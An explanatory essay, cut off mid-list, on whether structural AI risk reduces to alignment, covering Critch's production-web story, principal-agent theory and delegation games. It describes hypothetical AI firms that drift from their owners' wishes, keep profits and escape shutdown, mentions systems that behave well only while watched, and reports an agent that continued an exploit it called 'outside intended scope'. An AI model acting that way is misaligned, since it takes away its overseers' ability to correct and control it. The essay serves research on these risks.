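# Research priorities and the question whether structural AI risk reduces to alignment

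## Structural risk, misalignment and the three answers

Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions, where no single accident or misuse explains the harm. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate problem from alignment. Some think structural harm would not occur if every AI system did what the party in charge of it wanted, so research on individual systems already covers it. Others think the harm could occur even then, and that preventing it requires separate work on agreements between AI systems, on law and oversight, or on institutions that can withstand a shock. Because money and skilled people are scarce, the disagreement affects what funders should pay for and what researchers should study.

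### Accident, misuse and structure

For years most analysts sorted AI risks into two groups. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt politics. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm, and they added a structural perspective. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and in a prominent interpretation of the war's origins, this was one of the causes. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

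The structural perspective includes a test of whether one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. After an accident, one can usually point to an engineer who could have taken more care, and after misuse, to a malicious person who could have chosen not to act. In a structural case, the level of risk would have stayed roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

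Job applications are a more everyday example. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that many institutions rely on submissions taking effort, and that AI removes that effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people want work and 100 employers have one vacancy each. If everyone writes ten letters by hand, each employer receives about 20. If everyone uses an AI assistant to apply everywhere, each employer receives 200, and the same number of people find work. This happens even though no assistant malfunctions and no applicant means any harm. An applicant who goes back to ten letters removes 90 of the 20,000 letters, less than half of one per cent, and hurts only their own chances.

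Larger structural risks have the same form. Better data collection and processing could let one state locate another's hidden missiles, which would push even a defensively minded government to escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without being used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention the erosion of privacy and the risk of monopoly where AI favours big companies. The most extreme case is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation step by step.

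Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, list four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but stress that real scenarios will often mix them. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, go further and treat structure primarily as a way of looking at any risk, so they see little sense in asking what proportion of AI risk "is structural". They would rather ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. A funder who wants to put a number on structural risk has to say which of these the number refers to.

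### Principals, agents and alignment

The dispute about structural risk uses terms from the study of delegation. A principal delegates a task, and an agent, which can be a person, firm or AI system, acts on the principal's behalf. One party can be both. A company's board, for example, is the agent of the shareholders and the principal of the managers. In the account of delegation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), an institution can also count as a single principal, provided it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

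Single-single alignment means that one AI system is trying to do what its one principal wants. The definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment". Alignment in this sense describes a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them is aligned even if the principal prefers oranges.

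It also leaves out whether the principal's aims are good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a very capable aligned system would bring a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because it would pursue a malicious user's goals as faithfully as anyone else's. That is a serious problem for alignment as a complete safety plan, but it doesn't settle anything about structural risk, which can arise without malice.

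Principal-agent failure is broader than misalignment and covers any case in which an agent, human or artificial, does not serve the party it acts for. Examples include a misaligned AI system, a minister who favours a future employer over the voters, and an assistant that is willing but too incompetent to be of use to its principal. Such an assistant is still aligned by Christiano's definition.

### The three answers

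With these terms the positions on structural risk can take an exact form.

- (a) Structural risk reduces to misaligned AI. If every AI system were trying to do what its principal wanted, structural catastrophes would not happen.
- (b) Structural risk reduces to principal-agent failure. Aligned AI systems would not be enough, because boards, firms and governments also fail those they serve, but if every agent served its principal, structural catastrophes would not happen.
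- (c) Structural risk does not reduce. Such harm can occur when every agent, human and artificial, serves its principal.

The usual definitions of structural risk are compatible with (a), although they seem to exclude it. Shah and colleagues describe structural harms as ones that a change in "one system's alignment" would not have prevented, while (a) is about aligning every system. A defender of (a) can accept that fixing one system among many misaligned ones achieves nothing, and still expect the danger to disappear once all of them are aligned.

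The flood of job applications separates the answers better. Every assistant in it was aligned, so a defender of (a) has to treat it as a nuisance and argue that catastrophes are different, perhaps because capable and loyal systems would warn their principals in time. Someone who answers (b) will look for a human agent who failed. If employers pay a recruitment site to send them suitable candidates, but the site lets every letter through because it earns more that way, the site is failing its principals. Someone who answers (c) will say that the flood can happen without any such failure, because each assistant serves its applicant, each recruiter serves an employer, and nobody has the task of limiting the total number of applications.

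Several researchers defend (c) for much larger harms. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, write that capable, aligned agents with nearly identical objectives may still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". Critch and Krueger add a reason to expect many agents. They argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to reproduce it. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute conversation about that work, Critch says that existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners. He later turned this worry into a story about automated firms. Experiments support (c) less firmly than the arguments do. Großmann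 cites several studies in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their training or instructions would suggest, but concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

Loose wording can make (a) true without any evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "misaligned" for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If the reference point is society as a whole, nearly every disaster involving AI counts as misalignment, since society did not intend it. Critch and Krueger note that after a human extinction caused by AI, one could easily say that the technology had not done what humans would have wanted. Großmann objects that misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation that no observation could refute. He proposes fixing the alignment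 target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time.

Under answer (b), too, a group should count as a principal only if there is a real delegation to the agent, as there is from citizens to a government or from shareholders to a board. A firm does not become the agent of its competitors' workers, or of humanity, merely because its conduct affects them. Treating humanity as the principal of every agent would make (b) true by definition, without showing which work would help.

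With the meanings held fixed, answers (a) and (b) are claims about every structural catastrophe, while (c) is true if even one case is possible. A sound example of catastrophe among faithful agents would therefore establish (c), but it would not show that such cases are common, which matters at least as much to a funder. Someone can consistently believe (c) and think that most structural risk in practice comes from misaligned systems.

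### Cause and remedy

According to answer (a), structural catastrophes would not happen without misaligned AI systems. This causal claim does not imply that alignment research is the best way to prevent structural catastrophes, though people often make that inference.

On a hypothetical mountain road, ten people die every year. In each crash the driver was speeding and the brakes were faulty, and either a lawful speed or sound brakes would have saved the victim. An engineer who blames the brakes is therefore right that nobody would die on this road if all brakes worked. The local council can afford only one programme. Brake inspections would fix a fifth of the faulty brakes and save about two lives a year, while speed cameras would stop half the speeding and save about five. The council should buy the cameras, even if it fully agrees with the engineer about the brakes.

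Repairing the brakes could also save more lives than the cameras even if the causal claim were false. If faulty brakes played a part in only six of the ten deaths, the claim would be false, but a cheap recall that repaired every faulty brake would still save six people, one more than the cameras.

Incentives can lead people to disable a technical safeguard, as happened before one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better braking technology would not have helped while that pressure lasted.

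Four lines of work might reduce structural AI risk, and they compete for effort. Technical alignment is research on getting AI systems to try to do what their principals want, and on checking whether they do. It includes training with human feedback and tools for monitoring systems in use. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach and keep mutually beneficial agreements. A typical problem is how two AI negotiators with different principals can make promises that each side has reason to trust.

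Governance consists of the rules, agreements and oversight that bind those who develop and deploy AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) uses the term broadly, to include norms and institutions as well as the policy and research efforts to make AI go well. Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and populations to absorb AI-related harm, recover from it and keep control. Examples include using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly and preparing public offices for large numbers of machine-written filings.

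The remedy claim depends on how these lines of work affect one another, as well as on what causes the risks. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because such risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone. They add that alignment techniques would still help, since regulators could then require models to meet standards too fuzzy to write down as exact rules. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that technical researchers need only make individual systems reliable, because people will coordinate their use through ordinary politics. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which states signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. On the pessimistic view, coordination will come too late without technical preparation, as in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May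 2010, which resulted from competing traders' algorithms. Someone who takes the optimistic view can hold (c) and still put alignment research first.

### The order of the decision

A funder or researcher does best to start by testing the causal claim on a concrete case, after defining "aligned". The result bears on the reducible share, r, the fraction of structural risk that single-single alignment work can address. Under answer (a), r is at or near 1. The other two answers allow lower values but don't specify one.

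The next step is to judge what each line of work could achieve if the answer were (a), (b) or (c), and whether it could make anything worse. These judgements are needed to calculate the marginal value of each line, which is the reduction in risk from the next unit of money or labour. Two people who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about marginal value because one of them thinks that r is high or that governance is hopeless.

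The last step is to compare the result with what others are already doing. The next grant to a crowded field may achieve less than the first grant to an empty one, even if the crowded field addresses more of the risk.

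## Testing the answers on a failure story about automated firms

Andrew Critch's story about automated firms is a good test of the three answers, because people who accept most of its events disagree about what it shows. Critch wrote it to show how humanity could die out without any single person or machine being the cause. Several alignment researchers replied that the machines in it are misaligned in the ordinary sense, which would make the story an example for answer (a).

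### The production web

Critch (2021) first told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and Critch and Russell (2023) retold it with some changes in *TASRA*. "Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers exist side by side.

In the story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Versions of it spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes including chief executives. One company develops an engineering version, which can also upgrade the management software.

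Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 version, most people gain at first. Goods become cheaper, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and some dismissed workers receive enough severance pay to retire. Firms that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

Automated firms prefer to deal with one another because partners that work at machine speed close contracts sooner. Companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight start trading with a new kind of factory that can build almost anything. Eventually the companies and factories supply each other with everything they need, forming the production web, a closed loop of production and consumption that runs without human input.

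For a while the web still sells cheap goods to everyone else. Regulators cannot work out how it does so, because the firms leave few records that a person could read. Even board members no longer know whether their own companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell leave the ending open. People might manage to shut the firms down but endure decades of hardship as a result, fight the firms, or die out before they can organise a defence.

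In the 2021 version, each company's objective is, loosely, "maximizing production" within its industry. In the 2023 version, it is a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch wrote several variants of the story, all with the same outcome. In one the management software comes first, in another the engineering software does, and in a third the banks adapt to the new firms. He calls such a course of events a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one with "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to leave the others.

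In the production web, competition keeps automation going. If one firm refuses to automate, its rivals take its customers, and the total amount of automation hardly changes. Critch and Russell divide the causes into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Second, firms hand control to it to speed up their own work and their deals with other automated firms. Third, people fail to agree on when and how far to slow down. Fourth, once the automated firms form a closed loop, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

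Critch thinks this explanation is compatible with one that names the agents involved, and he compares the two to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body correctly. A robust agent-agnostic process is therefore not yet evidence for answer (c). If every lock on the market has the same flaw, a wave of burglaries will happen whichever houses the burglars choose, but sound locks would end it. Similarly, the production web might arise whichever firms take part, but only if they all run misaligned software.

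### Where an agent fails its principal

We can find out by checking each decision in the story for an agent acting against its principal. None does so in the early decisions. A manager who installs the assistant gets what she wanted. A firm that dismisses its workers may harm them, but it is not their agent, and its owners earn more. Trading with faster partners also serves the owners. Any failure has to come later, when the firms stop benefiting even their owners.

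Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the systems in the story are not aligned with the goals of their own users and owners. Critch asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or from a particular decision that one of the systems made.

Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment this discussion uses, answered by describing the decisions an aligned company would make. He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. Such a company would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as the others, but its proceeds would go to its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other firms work to secure electricity. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things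 were heading. Christiano's argument requires the company to be aligned only with its shareholders, not with humanity as a whole, because shareholders also need food and oxygen.

Critch replied with a more detailed account of how a board loses control. At first the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, and may do so even after the system has warned that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. In this account, the failure is that the boards never agree to stop doing this, even though each wishes the others would. Antitrust law may be one of the obstacles.

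Nobody betrays a principal when the board cancels the meetings. The system gives an honest warning and follows an instruction, and the board picks the lesser evil. Christiano's objection is about what happens next. In his view, a system is a central case of misalignment if it keeps its principal content with each decision while drifting further from what the principal really wants, if it takes someone's property and won't return it on request, or if it behaves well only while somebody can check. He added that making no progress on alignment and deploying the machine learning of the time would produce exactly such systems.

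Ignorance alone could explain the drift, but it doesn't fit the rest of the story. A chief executive that no longer meets its board may not know what the board wants, and by Christiano's definition a well-meaning but ignorant system is still aligned. But a system that lacked only information would welcome correction and hand over its profits when the owners asked, whereas these companies benefit people less and less once they no longer need to appease them. On the details that Critch supplied, Christiano has the stronger argument, and Critch agreed to call the firms misaligned, although he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned".

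The new objective in the 2023 version does not change this result, because software that has learned from business leaders to pursue size and status is not trying to do what shareholders want. The new objective does make answer (b) more interesting, because leaders who pursue size and status at their owners' expense are already failing their principals, and the software would be copying this human failure. Another commenter made a related point about present-day firms, which try to raise the value of their shares. This is not the same as benefiting shareholders, since someone who lives next to a factory and owns shares in it can get richer from the shares while the factory makes them sick.

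### Alignment as a degree

Part of the dispute came from two uses of the word "aligned". Critch complained that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, while he himself meant a degree, or the process of raising it. He thought it dangerous to treat numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while doing the same with 1 gives 1.

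If each decision a company makes preserves 99.99 per cent of something its owners value, and the losses compound, about 37 per cent is left after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that nobody repairs the losses. A system that noticed and corrected its own errors would not decline like this, so the outcome depends largely on whether nearly aligned systems tend to become better or worse aligned. Critch doubted that many of them would correct themselves.

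Another commenter described how interaction could magnify small flaws in AI systems. In the example, two systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Both have been trained to play Nash equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the only such equilibrium is ruthless competition for resources, the two systems may make the Earth uninhabitable, although each is mostly aligned. The commenter doubted that capable aligned systems would act this way, because a system that chose its strategy by predicting what its principals would approve of would avoid an outcome they would hate.

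Christiano did not object to speaking of degrees of misalignment, but he did not consider the automated chief executives borderline cases. One reader suggested that the two men were imagining different meetings. A system was only slightly misaligned from the start if a small team can fix it in a couple of days, and deeply misaligned if fixing it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it.

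The meaning of answer (a) also depends on how aligned a system must be to count as "aligned". Critch expects companies to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to protect its owner's competitive position, which may be well short of what human survival requires. If "aligned" means good enough to sell, the production web is a counterexample to (a). If it means free of any drift that matters to the principal, the production web is not a counterexample, but market pressure alone may never produce the world (a) describes. A defense of (a) therefore needs to specify how much drift "aligned" allows.

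### How strong the competitive pressure is

Critch's argument requires competition strong enough to eliminate firms and people who spend resources on human ends. Christiano tested this with a calculation about saving. Suppose the average person saves and reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while one person saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that person's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half.

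The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the slower saver keeps

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of the original share. The share falls to about 69 per cent, a loss of roughly a third instead of a half. In absolute terms this person is still about 6,900 times richer than before. Growth of 10,000-fold takes around 310 years at 3 per cent a year, or a little over 13 years in an economy that doubles annually.

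On either figure, a small difference in saving means that people who care about more than accumulation lose their share of wealth only slowly and can go on paying for the things they value. But the result is sensitive to the size of the difference. Under the same assumption, someone who saves 50 per cent would keep only about 1 per cent of their original share. Competition is therefore dangerous if human values are expensive to maintain, but Christiano thinks they are very cheap. He also pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect moves in the other direction, and that wars take even more.

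Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years of a race, when ignoring human values might bring a larger advantage. The firms in his story fail because human workers make them slow and expensive, not because they save too little. Christiano answers that an aligned firm would not need human workers either, so wages are the wrong cost to look at. The force of Critch's worry then depends on how much an automated firm is held back by staying answerable to its owners. Competition will rarely force anyone to give up oversight that takes a few minutes of a board's time, but if oversight halves the firm's speed, Critch's boards will behave as he describes.

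To show where a lasting advantage could come from, Critch imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A business subculture that puts efficiency first makes one culture more productive, which pushes the other to tolerate a similar subculture, in steps too small to alarm the leaders on either side. He added that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than mixed ones. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose ground, while one that sold them for the best price would be acting in the interest of the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but ordinary self-interest explains that equally well. The exchange produced no convincing example of production-minded firms cooperating better than the societies around them.

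### Who could stop the process

Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, argued that even strong competition between companies would not be enough, because governments have power over companies. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

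Suppose alignment works well enough that a government's AI advisers would not lie about an approaching catastrophe. They would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI is likely to kill everyone, including them. Only a handful of governments would need to agree on a slowdown, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Kosoy and others added that aligned systems could help design the agreements. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective single-single alignment would remove most of the risk. But he allowed that the great powers might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought this unlikely, and that AI might let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

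Shulman's argument is strongest against a slow decline like the one in the production web, where honest advisers would have years to warn people. It still requires leaders to believe the warnings and act, and Critch doubted that they would. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, in this century, two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control and safety until humans became extinct against their will. He gave at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system or group would take over the world. Both estimates were well below his estimates from three years earlier.

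These figures sort catastrophes by the number of parties involved, so they don't show that alignment work can address only 3 parts of the risk in 13. Shulman pointed out that a disaster with many parties can still consist of misaligned systems. For example, several companies, each afraid of falling behind, might release AI systems that escape control. Critch would count that as a race to the bottom, and better alignment might have prevented it. The estimates therefore give no value for the reducible share, r.

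### Two failures, each of them necessary

Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety strategy, discussed the production web in a newsletter alongside a similar story by Christiano. Critch had presented the production web as a failure of coordination, and Christiano had called his own story a failure of alignment. Shah thought neither story would be plausible if either failure disappeared or became much less severe. He reasoned that people with aligned systems would hear about the danger and could use those systems to avert it, and that people who coordinated well would not hand over control to systems they couldn't trust.

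Critch agreed that his story would not be plausible without the alignment failure, so he accepted the causal claim for that story. This concession is narrower than answer (a), which covers every structural catastrophe. It also does not support the remedy claim, because the same reasoning applies to coordination.

There is no single correct way to divide the blame between misalignment and failed coordination, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that companies widely deploy misaligned systems and, independently, a 40 per cent chance that governments and companies fail to agree on a slowdown. Catastrophe requires both, so its probability is 20 per cent. Either perfect alignment or perfect coordination would eliminate that risk. In this sense each failure is responsible for all of it, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent. Halving the probability of either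 failure would reduce the risk to 10 per cent.

Some formulas make such shares add up to 100. Critch once suggested dividing the credit between alignment and cooperation research by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds to a joint result. When two causes are both necessary, the rule gives half to each, however hard either is to remove, so a funder couldn't learn from it which failure is cheaper to reduce. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good on alignment, though he thought a person's interest in the subject mattered more.

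### Fixing intentions beforehand

Critch asked Kosoy whether she was judging the systems by their decisions or by how the story ended. The question anticipated Großmann's objection to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. Harm can be accidental even when a system is aligned, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. "Intention" is also easy to reinterpret afterwards, because it can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed.

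Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what its users wanted and knew at the time, the system did well. But if language models did severe damage decades later, judging the system by its consequences would mean reclassifying it as misaligned, and there is no obvious date at which such a judgement becomes final.

A misalignment finding can avoid this problem. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agent departed from an intention it could state at the time, and that would be true even if the attack had caused no damage.

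Anyone who tests the three answers on a failure story should therefore decide, before looking at the ending, who each agent's principal is, what that principal wants, and what would count as acting against it. The verdict on the production web changes with what the principal is taken to want. The table compares two standards, the board's literal instructions and what the board would have wanted for the shareholders if asked at the time.

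| The automated chief executive's conduct | By the board's instructions | By what the board wants for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the firm's managers with software | Faithful | Faithful |
| Gives a warning, then stops the meetings as told | Faithful | Faithful, if the board understood the warning |
| Says nothing as the owners lose control | Faithful, if nobody told it to report | Failure |
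| Keeps the profits when the owners ask for them | Failure | Failure |

Christiano's definition of alignment fits the last column better because he asks what the principal wants, not only what the principal has said. By that standard, an AI system clearly fails in the production web, so the story cannot serve as the example that answer (c) needs.

In a different version of the story, the catastrophe could happen even though the AIs were faithful to their boards. Every automated chief executive would report honestly, return the profits on request and warn its board about the water and the air. Every board would understand the warning and want to slow down, but would keep going because stopping alone would ruin its shareholders without saving anyone. The catastrophe would follow if the boards and their governments still failed to reach a lasting agreement. One commenter described a similar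 case in which military systems stumble into a war, and Shulman replied that systems that powerful would have seen it coming.

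## What principal-agent theory and delegation games show

Answer (b) traces structural catastrophes to agents, human or artificial, that fail those they serve. Economists have studied such failures for decades, and some think their findings should make us less afraid of delegating to AI. But most of that work covers one principal and one agent, while structural risk involves many of each. In delegation games, a newer kind of model, several principals send agents into the same situation. In some of these games, every agent is faithful and the principals still get almost none of what they could have had.

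### Agency rents and Hanson's objection

An agency rent is what an agent earns, beyond the pay it would have needed to take the job, because the principal can't observe everything the agent knows and does. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder by the day and doesn't know how long a roof takes. If the builder does five days' work and bills for eight, the extra three days' pay is a rent.

The economist Robin Hanson used this idea in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano. In the scenario, machine learning makes easily measured goals, such as profit, much easier to pursue than the goals people really have. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and advisers persuade investors that they are doing good when they aren't. Some AI systems also seek influence for themselves. People gradually lose control over society's direction, and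 eventually many automated systems may fail at once.

Hanson took Christiano to mean that agency losses would grow until people were far worse off than before, but he found it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the delegated activity. If delegation creates value of 100 and the principal loses 20 of it, ten times as much activity would create 1,000, of which the principal would lose 200. The principal's gain would rise from 80 to 800. Delegation would become a disaster only if losses grew much faster than benefits, and Hanson knew of nothing in the economic literature to support that. Agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet they earn only modest rents.

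He also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. It is not at all obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to argue for that claim.

Some of the factors that Hanson says make delegation harder could apply especially strongly to AI. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide their actions and coordinate easily, and many copies of one AI model may be good at both. However, AI agents may also face stiffer competition than human workers, because anyone with the hardware can run another copy, and this would reduce their rents.

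Christiano replied that the standard models assume an infinitely smart principal as well. He argued that if the principal's reasoning is limited, a gap in intelligence causes the same trouble as a gap in information. Hanson answered that a few models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't produce huge rents either.

Christiano's other reply was that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. AI systems could accumulate wealth and influence by doing useful work, and the damage would come later, if they used that influence against people. Similarly, if a bodyguard saved his wages, bought a gun and shot his employer, the murder would not be an agency rent. Christiano also changed the example of the young monarch so that the child suffers when the neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, because the child must then hand over more and more decisions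 to keep up. The pressure to delegate comes from the rivalry between the two kingdoms, which a model of one principal and one agent leaves out.

### What economists have not modelled

Principal-agent theory can help estimate rents when the task and the means of monitoring are known. Rents tend to rise when a job is complex and opaque, and to fall when several similar agents compete for it. But the results depend heavily on the details of each model, so the theory gives no general estimate of how large AI agents' rents would be.

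Principal-agent theory has even less to offer on agents more capable than their principals. Economists have seldom needed to model such agents, because they usually study a sophisticated firm dealing with a less sophisticated worker or customer. An extensive search in 2020, with advice from several contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

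Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett considered an AI system that is rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide and expected to capture and store the gas. If the system can also use a chemical reaction that the principal hasn't thought of and that would indirectly kill everyone, the reward may give it an incentive to do so. Garrett noted that such a model is easy to write down, but that economists pay it little attention because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumptions. Their lack of attention is therefore weak evidence that such an outcome couldn't happen.

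A further assumption is that courts enforce contracts. This is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as people, and perhaps for stronger ones if other AI systems help with enforcement. It fails for a system that no institution can restrain, the case that worries many alignment researchers.

Hanson was unimpressed by this list of gaps, since one can object to the assumptions of any theory. He argued that if principals in ordinary economic life often don't know what their agents might do, someone should model that and see what follows. His challenge is fair, but until someone builds such a model, the literature neither supports nor rules out an AI catastrophe through failed delegation, and a funder can't get a value for the reducible share, r, from it.

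### Objectives, information and principals

Principal-agent theory can still help sort the causes of failure. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the theory to distinguish three axes along which an AI system can be misaligned.

- On the objectives axis, the goal given to the system differs from the real goal. Software that predicts crime, for example, often learns from arrest records, which measure where the police have been more than where crimes happen.
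- On the information axis, people can't tell what the system is doing or what it is capable of, or can't prove it to a third party.
- On the principals axis, the system serves some people at the expense of others, as when it raises a company's profit and harms the public.

A system can do well on one axis and badly on another. LaCroix points out that in economics, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. With full information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what she wants. Without full information, an agent that shares all her goals may still act against her wishes by mistake. Such a mistake is a failure of delegation under answer (b), but not misalignment under answer (a).

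The principals axis needs more care because LaCroix counts everyone a system affects as a possible principal, even people who delegated nothing to it. This means (a) or (b) could again become true by definition. He partly avoids the problem by always asking for whom a system is aligned. He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, because institutions have to decide whose interests count when they conflict. That conclusion follows from his broad definition of alignment and doesn't show that single-single alignment would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

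### Two faithful cars

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) keeps a narrow definition of the principal but includes several principals. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and each principal, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's. The model can therefore separate failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together.

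In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). Route A is worth 6 and route B is worth 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. To isolate cooperation, suppose each passenger's payoff is the same as their car's.

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
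| **First car takes B** | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

The first number in each pair is the payoff to the first car and its passenger. If the other car takes route A, a car gets 3 from taking A and 2 from taking B. If the other car takes B, a car gets 6 from taking A and 0 from taking B. Route A is better for a car's passenger either way, so both cars take it and the average payoff is 3. If they had taken different routes, the average would have been 4.

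But the passenger sent along route B would get only 2, which is less than the 3 from sharing the motorway. Splitting up is attractive to both passengers only if they share the advantage fairly, for example by tossing a coin for the motorway. Each can then expect (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The loser of the toss would do better by breaking the agreement and taking the motorway anyway, so the cars need a way to commit to the agreement.

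In the original example, the first passenger prefers the beachfront, but her car doesn't share that preference. Both cars take the motorway, and the passengers' average utility is 2.5 when it could have been 5. If each car adopted its passenger's preferences and avoided any route that is never better for the passenger, the first would take the beachfront, the second would take the motorway, and the average would be 5. Alignment alone solves this version of the problem, but it can't solve the version in which both passengers want the motorway.

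### Four measures and a loss

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, which all run from 0 to 1, and then ask how they affect the principals' loss.

- **Individual alignment (IA)** compares the preferences of an agent and its principal. After rescaling their payoffs so that only the preferences matter, it equals 1 minus half the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
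- **Individual capability (IC)** is the share of its attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. When the other car takes A, the choices are worth 3 and 2, so a car that takes A nine times out of ten averages 2.9 and scores 0.9.
- **Collective alignment (CA)** measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the welfare of the whole group.
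- **Collective capability (CC)** is the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the agents are sure to achieve. The baseline is the worst Nash equilibrium, adjusted for any individual mistakes.
- **Welfare regret** is the best average payoff the principals could have had minus the average they get.

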